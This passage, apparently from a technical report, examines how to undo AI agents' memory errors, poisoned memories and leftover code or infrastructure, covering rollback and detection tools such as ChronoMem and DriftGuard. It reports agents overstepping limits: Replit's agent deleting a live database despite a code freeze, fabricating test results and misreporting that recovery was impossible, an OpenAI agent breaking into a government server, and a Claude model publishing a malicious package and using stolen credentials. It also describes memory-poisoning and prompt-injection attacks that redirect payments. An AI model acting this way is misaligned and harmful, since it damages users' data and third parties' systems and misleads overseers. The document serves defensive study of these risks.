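where t is the time since the software last successfully retrieved it, and η and κ set the pace of forgetting. Take η as 30 days and κ as 1. A correct note that nobody has needed for 90 days falls to a weight of 0.05, and the software may discard it. The false note about Hannah's income, if her questions about money bring it up every week, never falls below 0.79. The formula measures how often the software uses a note, which is no guide to whether the note is true.

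Hannah would probably do better to correct the assistant's memory than only to delete entries from it. The entry "Still teaches chemistry; the resignation letter was her sister's" contradicts any copies of the mistake she hasn't found, as well as any the software creates later. In database terms, this is a compensating action. To check whether the correction worked, she should ask about rent again, because if she asks the assistant what it remembers, it may give only the summary, which OpenAI says can omit details.

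### Files that agents write for themselves

Agents that work on code often keep their memory in ordinary text files. OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both do this, and Reece (2026), a blogger who had been reviewing his own ChatGPT memories, found their approach "fairly transparent". *Agent Memory System*, one user's notes on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes an index file that points to other files on particular subjects, such as warnings about a program's build process. According to the notes, each file records what was true when it was written, so a warning about a bug can remain after the bug is fixed.

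The files may contain rules as well as facts. A developer who writes as cameron published a list of the files his agent had built up over months of conversation. One holds its identity and operating principles, another its general policies, and a third the lessons from his corrections, including strict rules of behaviour. A background program can leave observations in a separate file without interrupting anyone.

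A wrong rule in such a file does more damage than a wrong fact about a person. The note about Hannah's job matters when she asks about work or money, but a rule such as "never ask before changing a file" would apply to every task and could change how the agent edits its other rules. An agent might derive such a rule from one impatient remark. A developer can read these files and copy them before each change, though Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents had spread what they learned over six places.

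In September 2026 Meta (2026) described a more controlled arrangement for an internal agent that learns from the company's experts. The agent's knowledge is stored as text, separate from the part that governs how it reasons. When an expert corrects the agent, the system turns the correction into an update without retraining, and runs regression tests to check that what worked before still works. These updates are much closer to ordinary software releases than to the notes a personal assistant writes during a chat, and each one gives Meta a tested state to return to. A personal assistant can't easily do the same, because nobody has written tests for what is true about its user.

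### Memory poisoning

Hannah's case was an accident, but someone can also plant a false entry, which researchers call memory poisoning. An agent reads outside content while it works, such as a web page or an e-mail, and part of that content ends up in its memory. In a later session, the software retrieves the entry, and the agent acts on it as if the entry came from the agent's own experience. By then the user may be asking about something unrelated, and the original page may no longer exist.

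*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent attacks of this kind. Some plant an entry through a single tool call, and others through web content that the agent only viewed. Some entries stay dormant until a later session or a sensitive subject triggers them. Attackers can also split a harmful instruction into pieces that each look harmless. The review describes success rates as high, even against frontier agents.

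Such rates are hard to compare, because an attack has to pass several stages and studies may start at different ones. Suppose that an agent saves the planted text 90% of the time, retrieves it in half of the relevant sessions, and acts on it in 60% of the sessions where it appears. For one session the attack succeeds

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%

of the time. Researchers who put the entry into memory themselves and make sure that the agent retrieves it would report 60% for the same agent. Persistence raises the figure as well. Over 20 relevant sessions, if the chances are independent, the agent acts on the entry at least once in about 90% of cases. An operator who reads that an attack works 27% of the time should therefore ask over how many sessions.

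A planted entry is also hard to find afterwards. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One looks suspicious to automated filters but is harmless. Another looks routine but sends the payment to an address the attacker controls, so the agent gives away the user's credentials while it reports a successful booking. An operator who deletes only the suspicious entry leaves the dangerous one in place.

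Their remedy is to test what each memory does. They restart the agent from the moment before an action and replay the rest of the task twice, once with the memories unchanged and once with one of them rewritten to remove anything harmful. If the agent behaves differently, that memory caused the change. Testing five memories takes five extra replays for every action, which is too slow for live use, so they train a smaller model on the replays to estimate each memory's risk in advance.

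Testing memories one at a time can miss entries that have the same effect. In Hannah's summary, "Left teaching in July" and "On a reduced income" both lead to the advice about cheap flats. Removing only one doesn't change the advice, so each entry looks harmless when tested alone. An attacker could avoid detection in the same way by planting a falsehood twice, so an investigator has to remove related entries together.

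This risk extends beyond the laboratory because the assistants connect to other apps, and strangers can send e-mail to an inbox that ChatGPT or Gemini reads. Meta has added a second program, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an e-mail or makes a purchase. These checks can stop a harmful action, but the planted entry stays in memory and can influence the next suggestion.

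### An older model with newer memories

If an operator reverts only the model, the old weights W_0 read the current memory M_t:

answer = F_{W_0}(C_t, R(M_t, q), q)

OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and said afterwards that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. An old program may crash on data that a newer one has saved, but any language model can read a paragraph of English, so a mismatch between a restored model and memories saved by a newer one produces no error message. The online shop's old program similarly displayed Ruth Lang's former surname without an error.

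After a rollback, the older model may use the newer model's notes badly. The newer model might write "do the tax return the usual way" because it can find last year's conversation and work out the steps, whereas the older model might guess them. The notes may also mention tools that the older model has never used, or omit something that the newer one didn't need.

Models also differ in how far they follow the same record. Shao and colleagues tested models with misleading customer ratings, and Liu and colleagues later repeated the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 made unsafe choices in more than half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. It is uncertain whether the two sets of cases are comparable, but if they are, a firm that went back from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4 with such records in memory would bring the unsafe choices back. Going back from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5 might instead reduce unsafe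 choices, since GPT-5.2 did worse in the tests. Notes can also transfer well, as the rewritten instruction file from Moltbook did on four models.

Neither study was designed to compare a model with its predecessor, but an operator could do so before an emergency. The operator would copy the current memory, keep an earlier copy, and test the same requests on all four combinations of old or new model with old or new memory. Suppose the old model handles 95% of requests acceptably with the old memory but 80% with the new one, while the new model handles 95% with either. The operator could then safely restore the old model only by also restoring the old memory or by repairing the notes in the new memory first.

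Outside emergencies, models already read notes that other models wrote. Google's *Make the switch* invites people to ask another company's assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, and Anthropic offers a similar prompt for moving to Claude. Muse may leave a weaker model with a stronger model's notes, as a rollback does. Muse Wonder will reach paying subscribers first, and an earlier model, Muse Spark, has powered the agent since its launch. Griffin reports that Meta is also developing smaller versions of Wonder that cost less to run. A subscriber who cancels after six months of using Wonder would presumably go back to a weaker model, with Wonder's notes still in memory. Meta did not explain in either announcement how it would handle those notes.

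In September, Meta promised to release a version of Muse later in the year that would encrypt the virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read the contents. If a faulty model left bad notes there, Meta could restore the old model for everyone, but it couldn't search users' memories for the notes.

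## Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state

Hannah could correct a mistake in her assistant's memory, but she couldn't return the whole memory to its February state. ChatGPT's version history covers only saved facts. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete tool for agents, which saves the entire long-term memory after every change and goes back to an earlier version when the user asks in ordinary words. Restoring a saved version is straightforward, but in the researchers' tests the tool usually chose the wrong one.

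### How ChronoMem saves and restores

ChronoMem runs inside the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's free toolkit for building agents. It keeps an event log, which lists every change to memory in order, and a snapshot for each change, which is a complete copy of the memory at that point. With e_1, e_2 and so on as the logged events, the snapshot for version j is

S_j = snap(e_1, e_2, …, e_j)

A pointer called HEAD marks the active version, and the agent may read only that version. If HEAD moves back to version 41, the agent's memory searches should return the same results as if version 42 and later versions had never existed.

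Suppose a user's memory is at version 41 and gives Boston as home. The user then says "I moved to NYC", which is the example in the paper. ChronoMem responds in four steps:

1. It adds the statement to the log, with a sequence number and the time.
2. It takes a snapshot of the whole memory, which now gives New York as home.
3. It writes a short description of what changed, including a one-line summary.
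4. It saves all this as version 42 and moves HEAD there.

The steps form a single database transaction, so a crash halfway through leaves the memory at version 41.

Later, version 43 records that the user's passport expires in June, and version 44 that the user wants a gym in Brooklyn. Then the move falls through, and the user says, "Undo what I told you about moving to New York." ChronoMem searches the short descriptions in two ways, once for shared words and once for similar meaning, and combines the two rankings:

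score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

The description of version 42 contains "NYC" instead of the user's "New York", so it might rank third by matching words but first by meaning. Its score would then be 1/63 + 1/61, or 0.0323. If version 44's description mentions New York, it might rank first by matching words and fifth by meaning, for a score of 1/61 + 1/65, or 0.0318. Another model then compares the leading candidates with the request and makes the final choice.

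Version 42 matches the request best, but the user wants the state before it. The published procedure has no separate step for going back one version, so the model that makes the final choice has to choose version 41 itself. If it does, ChronoMem loads snapshot 41, moves HEAD there and deletes versions 42 to 44. The table compares the result with a rollback of the home entry alone.

| Entry | At version 44 | Whole memory back to version 41 | Only the home entry reverted |
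|---|---|---|---|
| Home | New York | Boston | Boston |
| Passport | Expires in June | (missing) | Expires in June |
| Gym | Wants one in Brooklyn | (missing) | Wants one in Brooklyn |

The user would probably want the agent to keep the passport date and forget the gym, but neither method does this. Restoring the whole memory gives a consistent state but discards unrelated facts such as the passport date. Reverting only the gym entry keeps those facts, but it also keeps any that depended on the mistake.

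### How often it found the right version

Su and colleagues adapted two existing benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information in stages, with frequent updates. After the agent had taken in a whole conversation, they asked it to go back to an earlier point and then asked for an answer or a summary as of that point. The requests to go back used wording such as "go back to when" some fact "was true", and a language model reworded them for variety.

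The researchers banned dates and version numbers from the requests, which makes the test harder than real life, where a user can say "before last Tuesday". They also removed any request that could refer to more than one point in the conversation, which makes the test easier.

ChronoMem chose exactly the right version for 20.5% of the LoCoMo requests. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports 33.4% in its table and 39.4% in its text. Without the model that makes the final choice, the combined search was exactly right for 12.0% of LoCoMo requests and 24.3% of MemoryAgentBench requests. ChronoMem's choice was within two versions of the target for 31.2% of LoCoMo requests and 58.0% of MemoryAgentBench requests.

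A wrong choice matters more because ChronoMem deletes every version after the one it restores. If the user wants version 41 and the system picks version 12, it deletes versions 13 to 44, including the one the user asked for. Su and colleagues don't say whether ChronoMem also deletes the log entries. If it keeps them, a developer could rebuild version 41 from the first 41 events.

It would be safer to show the user the five best candidates and delete nothing until the user confirms one. The right version was among the top five for 38.9% of the LoCoMo requests and, according to the table, 60.2% of the others, so many users would still have to look further.

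The researchers compared ChronoMem with three simpler ways to make an agent act as if its memory had returned to an earlier state. The first adds the rollback instruction to the question and leaves the memory unchanged. The second gives the model the full conversation and tells it to ignore everything after the chosen point. The third searches old memories for relevant passages without restoring a version. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the output of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, matches reference answers or summaries.

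| Method | LoCoMo questions | MemoryAgentBench questions | LoCoMo summaries | MemoryAgentBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| Full conversation plus instruction | 19.3 | 21.3 | 17 | 8 |
| Search without a version | 28.9 | 35.5 | 21 | 3 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 | 25 | 13 |

ChronoMem also came first with the two other models, which had 7 billion weights each. Su and colleagues conclude that telling an agent to forget is unreliable, so the software has to restore the old state. The evidence for this is limited because all three models are small, and a frontier model might be much better at ignoring later events when told to. The instruction alone scored near zero, probably because the model lacked the text it needed. Contamination by later events is a less likely cause, because the method that exposed the model to every later event did far better.

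ChronoMem also answered correctly more often than it chose the right version. This can happen because a version from slightly after the target usually still contains the fact in question, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent returned to the right version. The researchers planned to report answers that relied on later information where they could, but their tables don't count them.

### The cost of a full copy at every write

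Suppose an agent writes to its memory 1,000 times, and each write adds one kilobyte. The first snapshot holds one kilobyte, the second two, and the last 1,000:

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 kilobytes

If an agent saves a full copy of its memory after every write, 1,000 writes of one kilobyte each produce a one-megabyte memory and about 500 megabytes of snapshots. The total grows with the square of the number of writes, so 10,000 writes would need about 50 gigabytes. That could be manageable for a single user, but a company with a million users at 1,000 writes each would need 500 terabytes.

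Su and colleagues say that ChronoMem uses more storage to make restoration fast, but they report no storage figures. They describe no compression and no expiry date for old snapshots.

An operator could instead combine occasional full copies with a log, as PostgreSQL does. With a snapshot after every 100 writes, the ten snapshots take up 5.5 megabytes and the log takes up 1 megabyte. The software replays at most 99 events to restore any version.

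Replaying a log restores an agent's memory exactly only if the log records each change itself, such as "home: New York". If it records only what the user said, a language model has to work out the change again and may reach a different result. This is a good reason to keep some full snapshots.

### Narrower tools from Google and OpenAI

Companies already offer tools that undo less. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service that saves a new revision of an entry whenever the entry changes. A developer can return one entry to an earlier revision by giving that revision's identifier. The last column of the Boston table shows the result.

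For each revision it generates, the service records what it took from the source before merging that information with existing memory. Developers can also label revisions with their source. If a document turns out to be false, a developer can use these records to look for the revisions it produced, one entry at a time.

Revisions expire after 365 days by default, and developers can change this period or turn revisions off. When the service deletes an entry, its revisions last only another 48 hours. The service automatically deletes entries that it classifies as invalidated by new information. If a false statement causes it to delete a true entry, the operator has two days to notice before the revisions expire.

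A developer could approximate a full restore by returning every entry to its last revision before a chosen date and deleting all entries created since. Google Cloud doesn't describe a single command for this, and the result would lack any entry deleted more than 48 hours before the restore.

Other tools work on a single conversation. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains how ADK undoes a request and everything after it. If a user has made requests A, B and C, and the developer undoes B, the session returns to its state after A. The undone requests stay in the log for later analysis, but ADK doesn't send them to the model. Rewinding doesn't change data shared across the app or the user's sessions. ADK also doesn't update everything in one transaction, so Google advises against rewinding a session that is in use.

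OpenAI's toolkit for agents has simpler commands, including one that removes the latest item from a conversation and one that removes every item. For example, a user who asked for 2 + 2 but meant 2 + 3 can have the answer and the question removed and ask again.

| Tool | What it takes back | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | All long-term memory | The open conversation and outside systems |
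| Google's memory revisions | One entry | All other entries, including any based on that one |
| Google's session rewind | One session's data and files, from a chosen request onwards | Data shared between sessions, and outside systems |
| OpenAI's session history | The latest items, or the whole conversation | Anything stored outside the conversation |

An operator may need two of these at once. For example, if ChronoMem restores the user's saved home city to Boston while the open conversation still contains "I moved to NYC", the model will read that message and may save New York again.

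### Finding the entry that caused the trouble

The user from Boston knew what to undo, but an operator whose agent has started paying the wrong account may not know which entry is responsible or when it was added. DriftGuard, the method by Pan and colleagues, can help by replaying a task with one memory rewritten.

The researchers count a memory as harmful if rewriting it in a replay changes the agent's next action, stops an attack or a breach of the rules, or lets a failed task succeed. Because agents don't always act the same way twice, the researchers run each comparison three times and take the majority result. They also train a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, to predict these results.

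In tests on three collections of memory attacks against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful memories when allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones by mistake. Claude Opus 5, the best alternative, caught 53%, 56% and 40% when given some worked examples.

In the hardest collection, only about 4% of the memories were harmful. Among 1,000 memories, DriftGuard would catch 23 of the 41 harmful ones and also flag 96 harmless ones, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be false. That is tolerable if a warning leads only to a small edit, but an operator who rolled back the memory at every warning would usually discard good memories because of a false warning.

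DriftGuard uses another language model to rewrite each flagged memory before the agent reads it, removing the suspicious part and keeping the rest. Across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence and 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. In the worst case, where attackers had planted dormant memories, the agent completed 11.5% of its tasks without DriftGuard and 56.1% with it. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task.

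These results depend on a warning threshold that the researchers set separately for each benchmark using labelled examples. An operator facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have such examples, and Pan and colleagues say their method may not remain safe against unseen attacks. The published procedure changes only what the agent reads at that step, and doesn't include removing the entry from storage.

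DriftGuard's findings could help an operator choose which version to restore, though the tool doesn't make the choice itself. If the log shows that the harmful entry was added in version 612, version 611 is the latest one without it. The operator can delete the entry and keep everything else if few later entries depend on it, but going back to version 611 may be less work if many do, as with Hannah's supposed loss of income. Neither research team has tested the two tools together.

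An operator could use binary search to find the last clean version of an agent's memory, as Cursor could with its checkpoints. Searching 1,000 versions would take about ten tests. But a dormant poisoned entry passes any test that doesn't contain its trigger, so the search could pick a version that is already poisoned. Replaying old versions also works only if the operator has saved the agent's tools and environment as well as its memory.

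### Checking memories before storing them

An operator would have fewer bad versions to sort through if the software rejected false entries at the start. Lam and colleagues propose this in a design called the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. A program stands between the agent and its memory and compares every proposed entry with a set of protected core facts. If the entry contradicts them, the program rejects it:

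M_t = M_{t−1} ∪ ΔM if ΔM is consistent with the core facts, and M_t = M_{t−1} otherwise

Here M_t is the memory after step t and ΔM is the proposed addition.

Under this rule, if "lives in Boston" is a core fact, the program rejects "I moved to NYC" even when it is true. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using a change of address as their own example, and call telling an error from a real update an open challenge. Google Cloud's service may instead update or delete an old memory when new information contradicts it.

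The rule also misses falsehoods that don't contradict a core fact. For example, a planted note with an attacker's payment address would pass if no core fact mentions payments. For such cases, the framework also requires proof that an entry came from a trusted source when the agent reads it from memory.

The framework's last component is a log of what people said, which is kept beside the working memory and cannot be changed. In the framework's example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". After several rewrites, the memory records that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. Periodically correcting the memory against the log would restore the original preference.

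The researchers give a bound on how far the memory's meaning can drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites can reach Tε, but correcting the memory every N rewrites keeps it near Nε. On their scale, where 0 means the same meaning and 1 an unrelated one, an error of 0.001 per rewrite could add up to 0.5 after 500 rewrites, while correction every 20 rewrites would hold the total to about 0.02. The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small fixed error, which is hard to ensure because a language model would probably do the correcting.

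There are no experimental results for the framework. Lam and colleagues present it as a set of design principles with hypotheses for others to test, and they expect the checks to slow the agent down.

### What a restored memory leaves behind

Even a perfect restoration covers only the copies that the software tracks. ChronoMem updates its own database in one transaction and then tries to update any separate search index to match, but this second step may fail. If it does, the index may still hold the note about the Brooklyn gym. IQ AI, which makes a separate agent toolkit also called ADK, warns that its rewind function leaves entries in such search databases.

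Other agents may have copies too. If the user's assistant told a travel-booking agent that the user lives in New York, the booking agent keeps that fact in its own memory, which the assistant's operator may not be able to access.

Logs and snapshots also make it hard to delete an entry permanently. After 1,000 writes, an entry from the first write is in all 1,000 snapshots and in the log. To delete it completely, the operator has to edit every copy, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping a history that nobody can alter.

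Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo its actions, and it can make the agent forget them. Suppose that after hearing about the move, the agent cancelled the user's internet connection in Boston and recorded this in memory. After a restore to version 41, the memory lists Boston as the user's home and contains no record of the cancellation. The agent has no reason to order a new connection, and it can't explain why the old one stopped. Before restoring an old version, an operator should list the agent's external actions since that version and give the list to the restored agent.

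## Code, data and infrastructure that agents leave behind

An agent that writes software leaves nearly all of its work outside itself, in code that other people build on, in databases and on servers, so going back to an older model doesn't change that work. How much of it anyone can undo depends on what other systems saved while the agent worked and on who controls the place where the work is now stored.

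### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an application for his company, SaaStr, with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its customers. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and repeated the instruction several times. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It had also made up test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

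The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. In his next post on the subject, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it manually, and SFist (2025) that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Both can be true if Lemkin started a rollback that used copies Replit had kept. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a feature that returned the code, the database and the agent's conversation to an earlier save point. Neon, a database company that works with Replit, describes how these save points generally work. Each one pairs a copy of the code and of the agent's memory with a moment in the database's history, and Neon can rebuild the database as it stood at that moment.

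So the platform had probably saved a known good version of the database automatically, in a place the agent's deletion did not reach. Switching to an older model would not have restored the data. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. Replit blamed a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. A customer who believed the agent could have abandoned data that still existed, so after an accident like this people should check the platform's documentation before they accept an agent's account of what is recoverable.

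Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback tools and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now leaves the database unchanged by default when a customer rolls back an application. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers restore live data separately, to a chosen point in the past 7 days on the Core plan or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans.

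Restoring code and data separately can leave old code reading newer data, as happened at the online shop that split its Name column. Neon recommends saving a copy of the database with every change an agent makes, so that code and data can be restored together. This suits an application still in development. Once customers are placing orders, restoring both discards any orders made since the copy was saved, so Replit's default is reasonable for live systems.

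The engineer Vanlightly recounts that a few days after Lemkin's accident, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. No platform keeps a history of the files on someone's own computer unless the owner has set up backups.

### Bun, rewritten in eleven days

People notice a missing database quickly. Code that works is harder to take back, because they start to rely on it.

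Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak, and that the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside developers. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

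Sumner supervised the agents alone, spending most of the time reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the translation in about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The rest of the time was spent mainly on getting it to compile and pass its tests.

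No person read all of the roughly one million new lines, though Sumner read many of them alongside the original code. For each piece, one copy of Claude wrote the code, and two others received only the changed lines and an instruction to find faults. The best evidence that the port worked was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in a third language, so Sumner could run it unchanged on the new version. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

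The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost identical in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the released program. That code did necessary work, so a feature for web developers broke in the release while the developers' own test builds ran normally. Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

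Bun 1.3.14, the last release in Zig, still exists and was good enough for millions of users. On 14 May, the day of the merge, going back to it would have meant discarding 11 days of work. Going back soon became harder. Anthropic's Claude Code has contained the Rust version since 17 June, which Willison (2026) checked by searching his own copy, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. Prisma, which hosts other companies' applications, launched a service on the Rust version after running into memory leaks with the old one. By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that the new version fixes, and a rollback would bring them all back.

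If Anthropic discovered a serious fault in Claude Fable 5 and withdrew it, Bun's Rust code would stay as it is. The earlier reviews would be less reassuring than they look, because the reviewers were copies of the same model and may have missed the same errors as the writers. Unlike most teams with agent-written code, Bun's engineers could compare each file with an original, in this case the Zig version. They would also have Sumner's written translation guide, which they could give to another model to redo the job.

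Bun was the largest of several such projects. Anthropic says that within a month its developers used Claude to migrate ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. It also said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Both claims are Anthropic's own counts of its product's work, and a share of merged code doesn't show how much of it people corrected before merging. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, an order to remove everything a faulty model had written would remove most of a company's recent code.

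### Work left in other people's systems

Lemkin and Sumner could at least reach the systems where the agents had worked. On 19 June 2026, while researching medical spending, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into an Australian government server that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the model had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data, seen patient records or arranged continuing access.

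The file was apparently harmless, but retiring the model would have changed nothing on the server, and sending an agent back in to remove the file would have been another unauthorised entry. OpenAI could delete its own copies of whatever the agent took and tell the owner what had happened. It had a record of the incident by 12 August, from a review of past runs, and sent the email on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Until then Services Australia didn't know that it had a weakness to repair. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

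During a security exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python components. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left it with access. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials the package collected there to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

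Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, explains why ordinary controls on an agent don't cover this case. The 15 systems fetched the package themselves, as such systems routinely do. The model had no information about them and never connected to them, so limiting which machines an agent can log in to would not have protected them.

PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, which stopped new downloads but had no effect on machines that had already run it. Somebody has to tell the owners of those machines, who then have to inspect them and replace any credentials the code could have read. Anthropic found this incident and two others in late July by reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations it could reach. Two of them had not noticed anything. Anthropic urged other labs to do similar reviews in *Investigating three real-world incidents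 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but labs can do so only if they have kept their records.

### Withdrawing a model that wrote 600 changes

Most of what a coding agent leaves behind is in its operator's own code, where the tools for undoing changes are better. Suppose a company merges 600 changes that a model wrote over three months, then withdraws the model, and later work depends on 150 of those changes.

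The company keeps its code in Git, the usual version-control program, which saves a snapshot of the files with every change. Comparing two snapshots shows exactly which lines a change added and removed. To revert change 37, Git makes a new change that removes the lines 37 added and restores the ones it removed, leaving everything merged since in place. It is harder to remove the effect of one training example from a model's weights.

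Git can do this mechanically for the 450 changes that nothing depends on. The other 150 fall into groups, whose sizes here are invented.

| Changes | Why they are difficult | What Git does | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Nothing later depends on them | Reverts them cleanly | Decide whether to revert, then rerun the tests |
| 60 | Later changes edited the same lines | Stops and reports a conflict | Choose line by line what to keep |
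| 70 | Later code calls functions they added | Reverts them without a warning | Review and keep the function, or rewrite it |
| 20 | They altered stored data | Restores the old code only | Convert the data back, or leave both in place |

The 70 changes are the most treacherous. Suppose change 37 added a function that calculates delivery charges, and a month later a colleague wrote a checkout page that uses it. Git detects no overlap between the two, so it reverts the function without a warning, and the checkout page stops working. If the revert restores an older function with the same name, the page runs but charges the wrong amount.

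The company could also return all of its code to its state three months ago, but that would discard everything its staff wrote since then, along with the model's work, which is mostly sound. If 3% of the model's 600 changes are faulty, reverting them all would remove 18 bad changes and 582 good ones.

Reviewing is slower but discards less. At half an hour for each of the 450 changes and three hours for each of the 150, the work comes to

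450 × 0.5 + 150 × 3 = 675 hours

or about a month for four people. The company can shorten this if it knows what was wrong with the model. If the model tended to leave out permission checks, staff might find that only 40 changes touch permissions and start there. If they suspect it of hiding faults on purpose, they can't rely on a narrow search.

Speed matters because the replacement model reads existing code before adding to it. If it copies a bad pattern from the 600 changes, the pattern spreads into code the withdrawn model didn't write, where a search by author won't find it.

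Git also has no record of what the agent did outside the code. Over three months it might have rented two servers, created an access key and scheduled a nightly job that e-mails a report to customers. These stay active after the model is gone. Some teams describe their servers in files they store with the code, and can compare those files with what is running. Others have to search their cloud account and guess who created each item.

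### Sandboxes, approvals and records

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as Replit's separate development database, where an agent can work without touching live systems. The separation works because the software enforces it, whereas Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction. Sumner had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Soon after he set the agents to work on the whole program, several ran Git commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, and he told them to stop using those commands. When some of Bun's tests threatened to use up the computer's resources, he decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit their memory and processing time. The machine still crashed several times. The package on PyPI came from an environment that was meant to be sealed, so operators have to test the sandbox too.

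Approval means that a person confirms an action before the agent carries it out. A team could check the nine or so changes that the model in the example merged each working day, but an agent may take hundreds of small steps to produce one change. People who have to approve every step soon approve without reading. Asking for approval only before irreversible steps is more practical, though somebody then has to decide which steps those are.

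*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls a write irreversible if no operation available at recovery time can restore the previous state using only the information available then. A write is any operation that changes something outside the agent. Whether a step is reversible therefore depends partly on what somebody saved beforehand. Deleting a customer's record is irreversible if no copy exists, but easy to reverse if the software copies the record first. Operators can reduce the number of steps that need approval by saving old values automatically, although sending messages and publishing packages will still need it.

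Records matter most at the start of a clean-up. The company in the example could sort its 600 changes only because it knew which ones the model had written. Git records the account that submitted a change, which is often the developer's own account even when an agent did the work. A more useful record names the exact version of the model and links to the log of the run. It should also cover the agent's actions outside the code, so that developers can write a compensating action for each kind in advance, such as cancelling a rented server. For a published package, the closest they can come is to withdraw it and warn everyone who downloaded it, but as with the 15 systems, this undoes only part of the harm.

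### Tracing an agent's steps backwards

El Hamraoui and colleagues, at the French engineering company Assystem, built a small program to help people work out where an agent went wrong during a task and what it changed after that. They call the problem drift, which here means that the agent loses sight of its task within a single run, for example because a web page contained a hidden instruction.

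How an operator can recover an agent after an error depends on what the agent did and whether the cause is still there. If the agent only read things and the cause has passed, the operator can delete the recent part of its conversation and let it continue from an earlier step. If the cause is still there, such as a malicious e-mail in the inbox, the agent also needs a warning, or it will open the same e-mail again. If the agent changed anything outside itself, deleting the conversation is not enough, because those changes remain.

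Suppose an agent has to reply to an invitation, and a separate detector raises an alarm at step 14. The recovery program examines that step and works backwards:

1. It decides whether the step served the task. Step 14 sent 80 dollars to a stranger, so it didn't.
2. It lists the writes in the step, here one payment.
3. It looks up the documentation of the payment app and judges whether the app offers a way to reverse the payment.
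4. It moves to step 13 and repeats the process, and stops after several consecutive steps that did serve the task.
5. It reports. If it found no writes, it sends the agent back to the last good step. If it found any, it hands the case to a person with an account of what the agent did.

The program never reverses a write, even one it has classified as reversible. As published, it starts at the step with the alarm and only works backwards, so if the agent kept running and made a second payment at step 15, the program would miss it.

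One small language model with 2 billion weights performs all five roles. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in the agent's messages, then tested the model on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for e-mail, music and payments. In the tests below, the main agent ran on GPT-4o, and the figures are the percentage of the tasks' goals that it achieved.

| Situation | Passing cause | Cause still present |
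|---|---|---|
| No malicious instruction | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Malicious instruction, no recovery | 0% | 0% |
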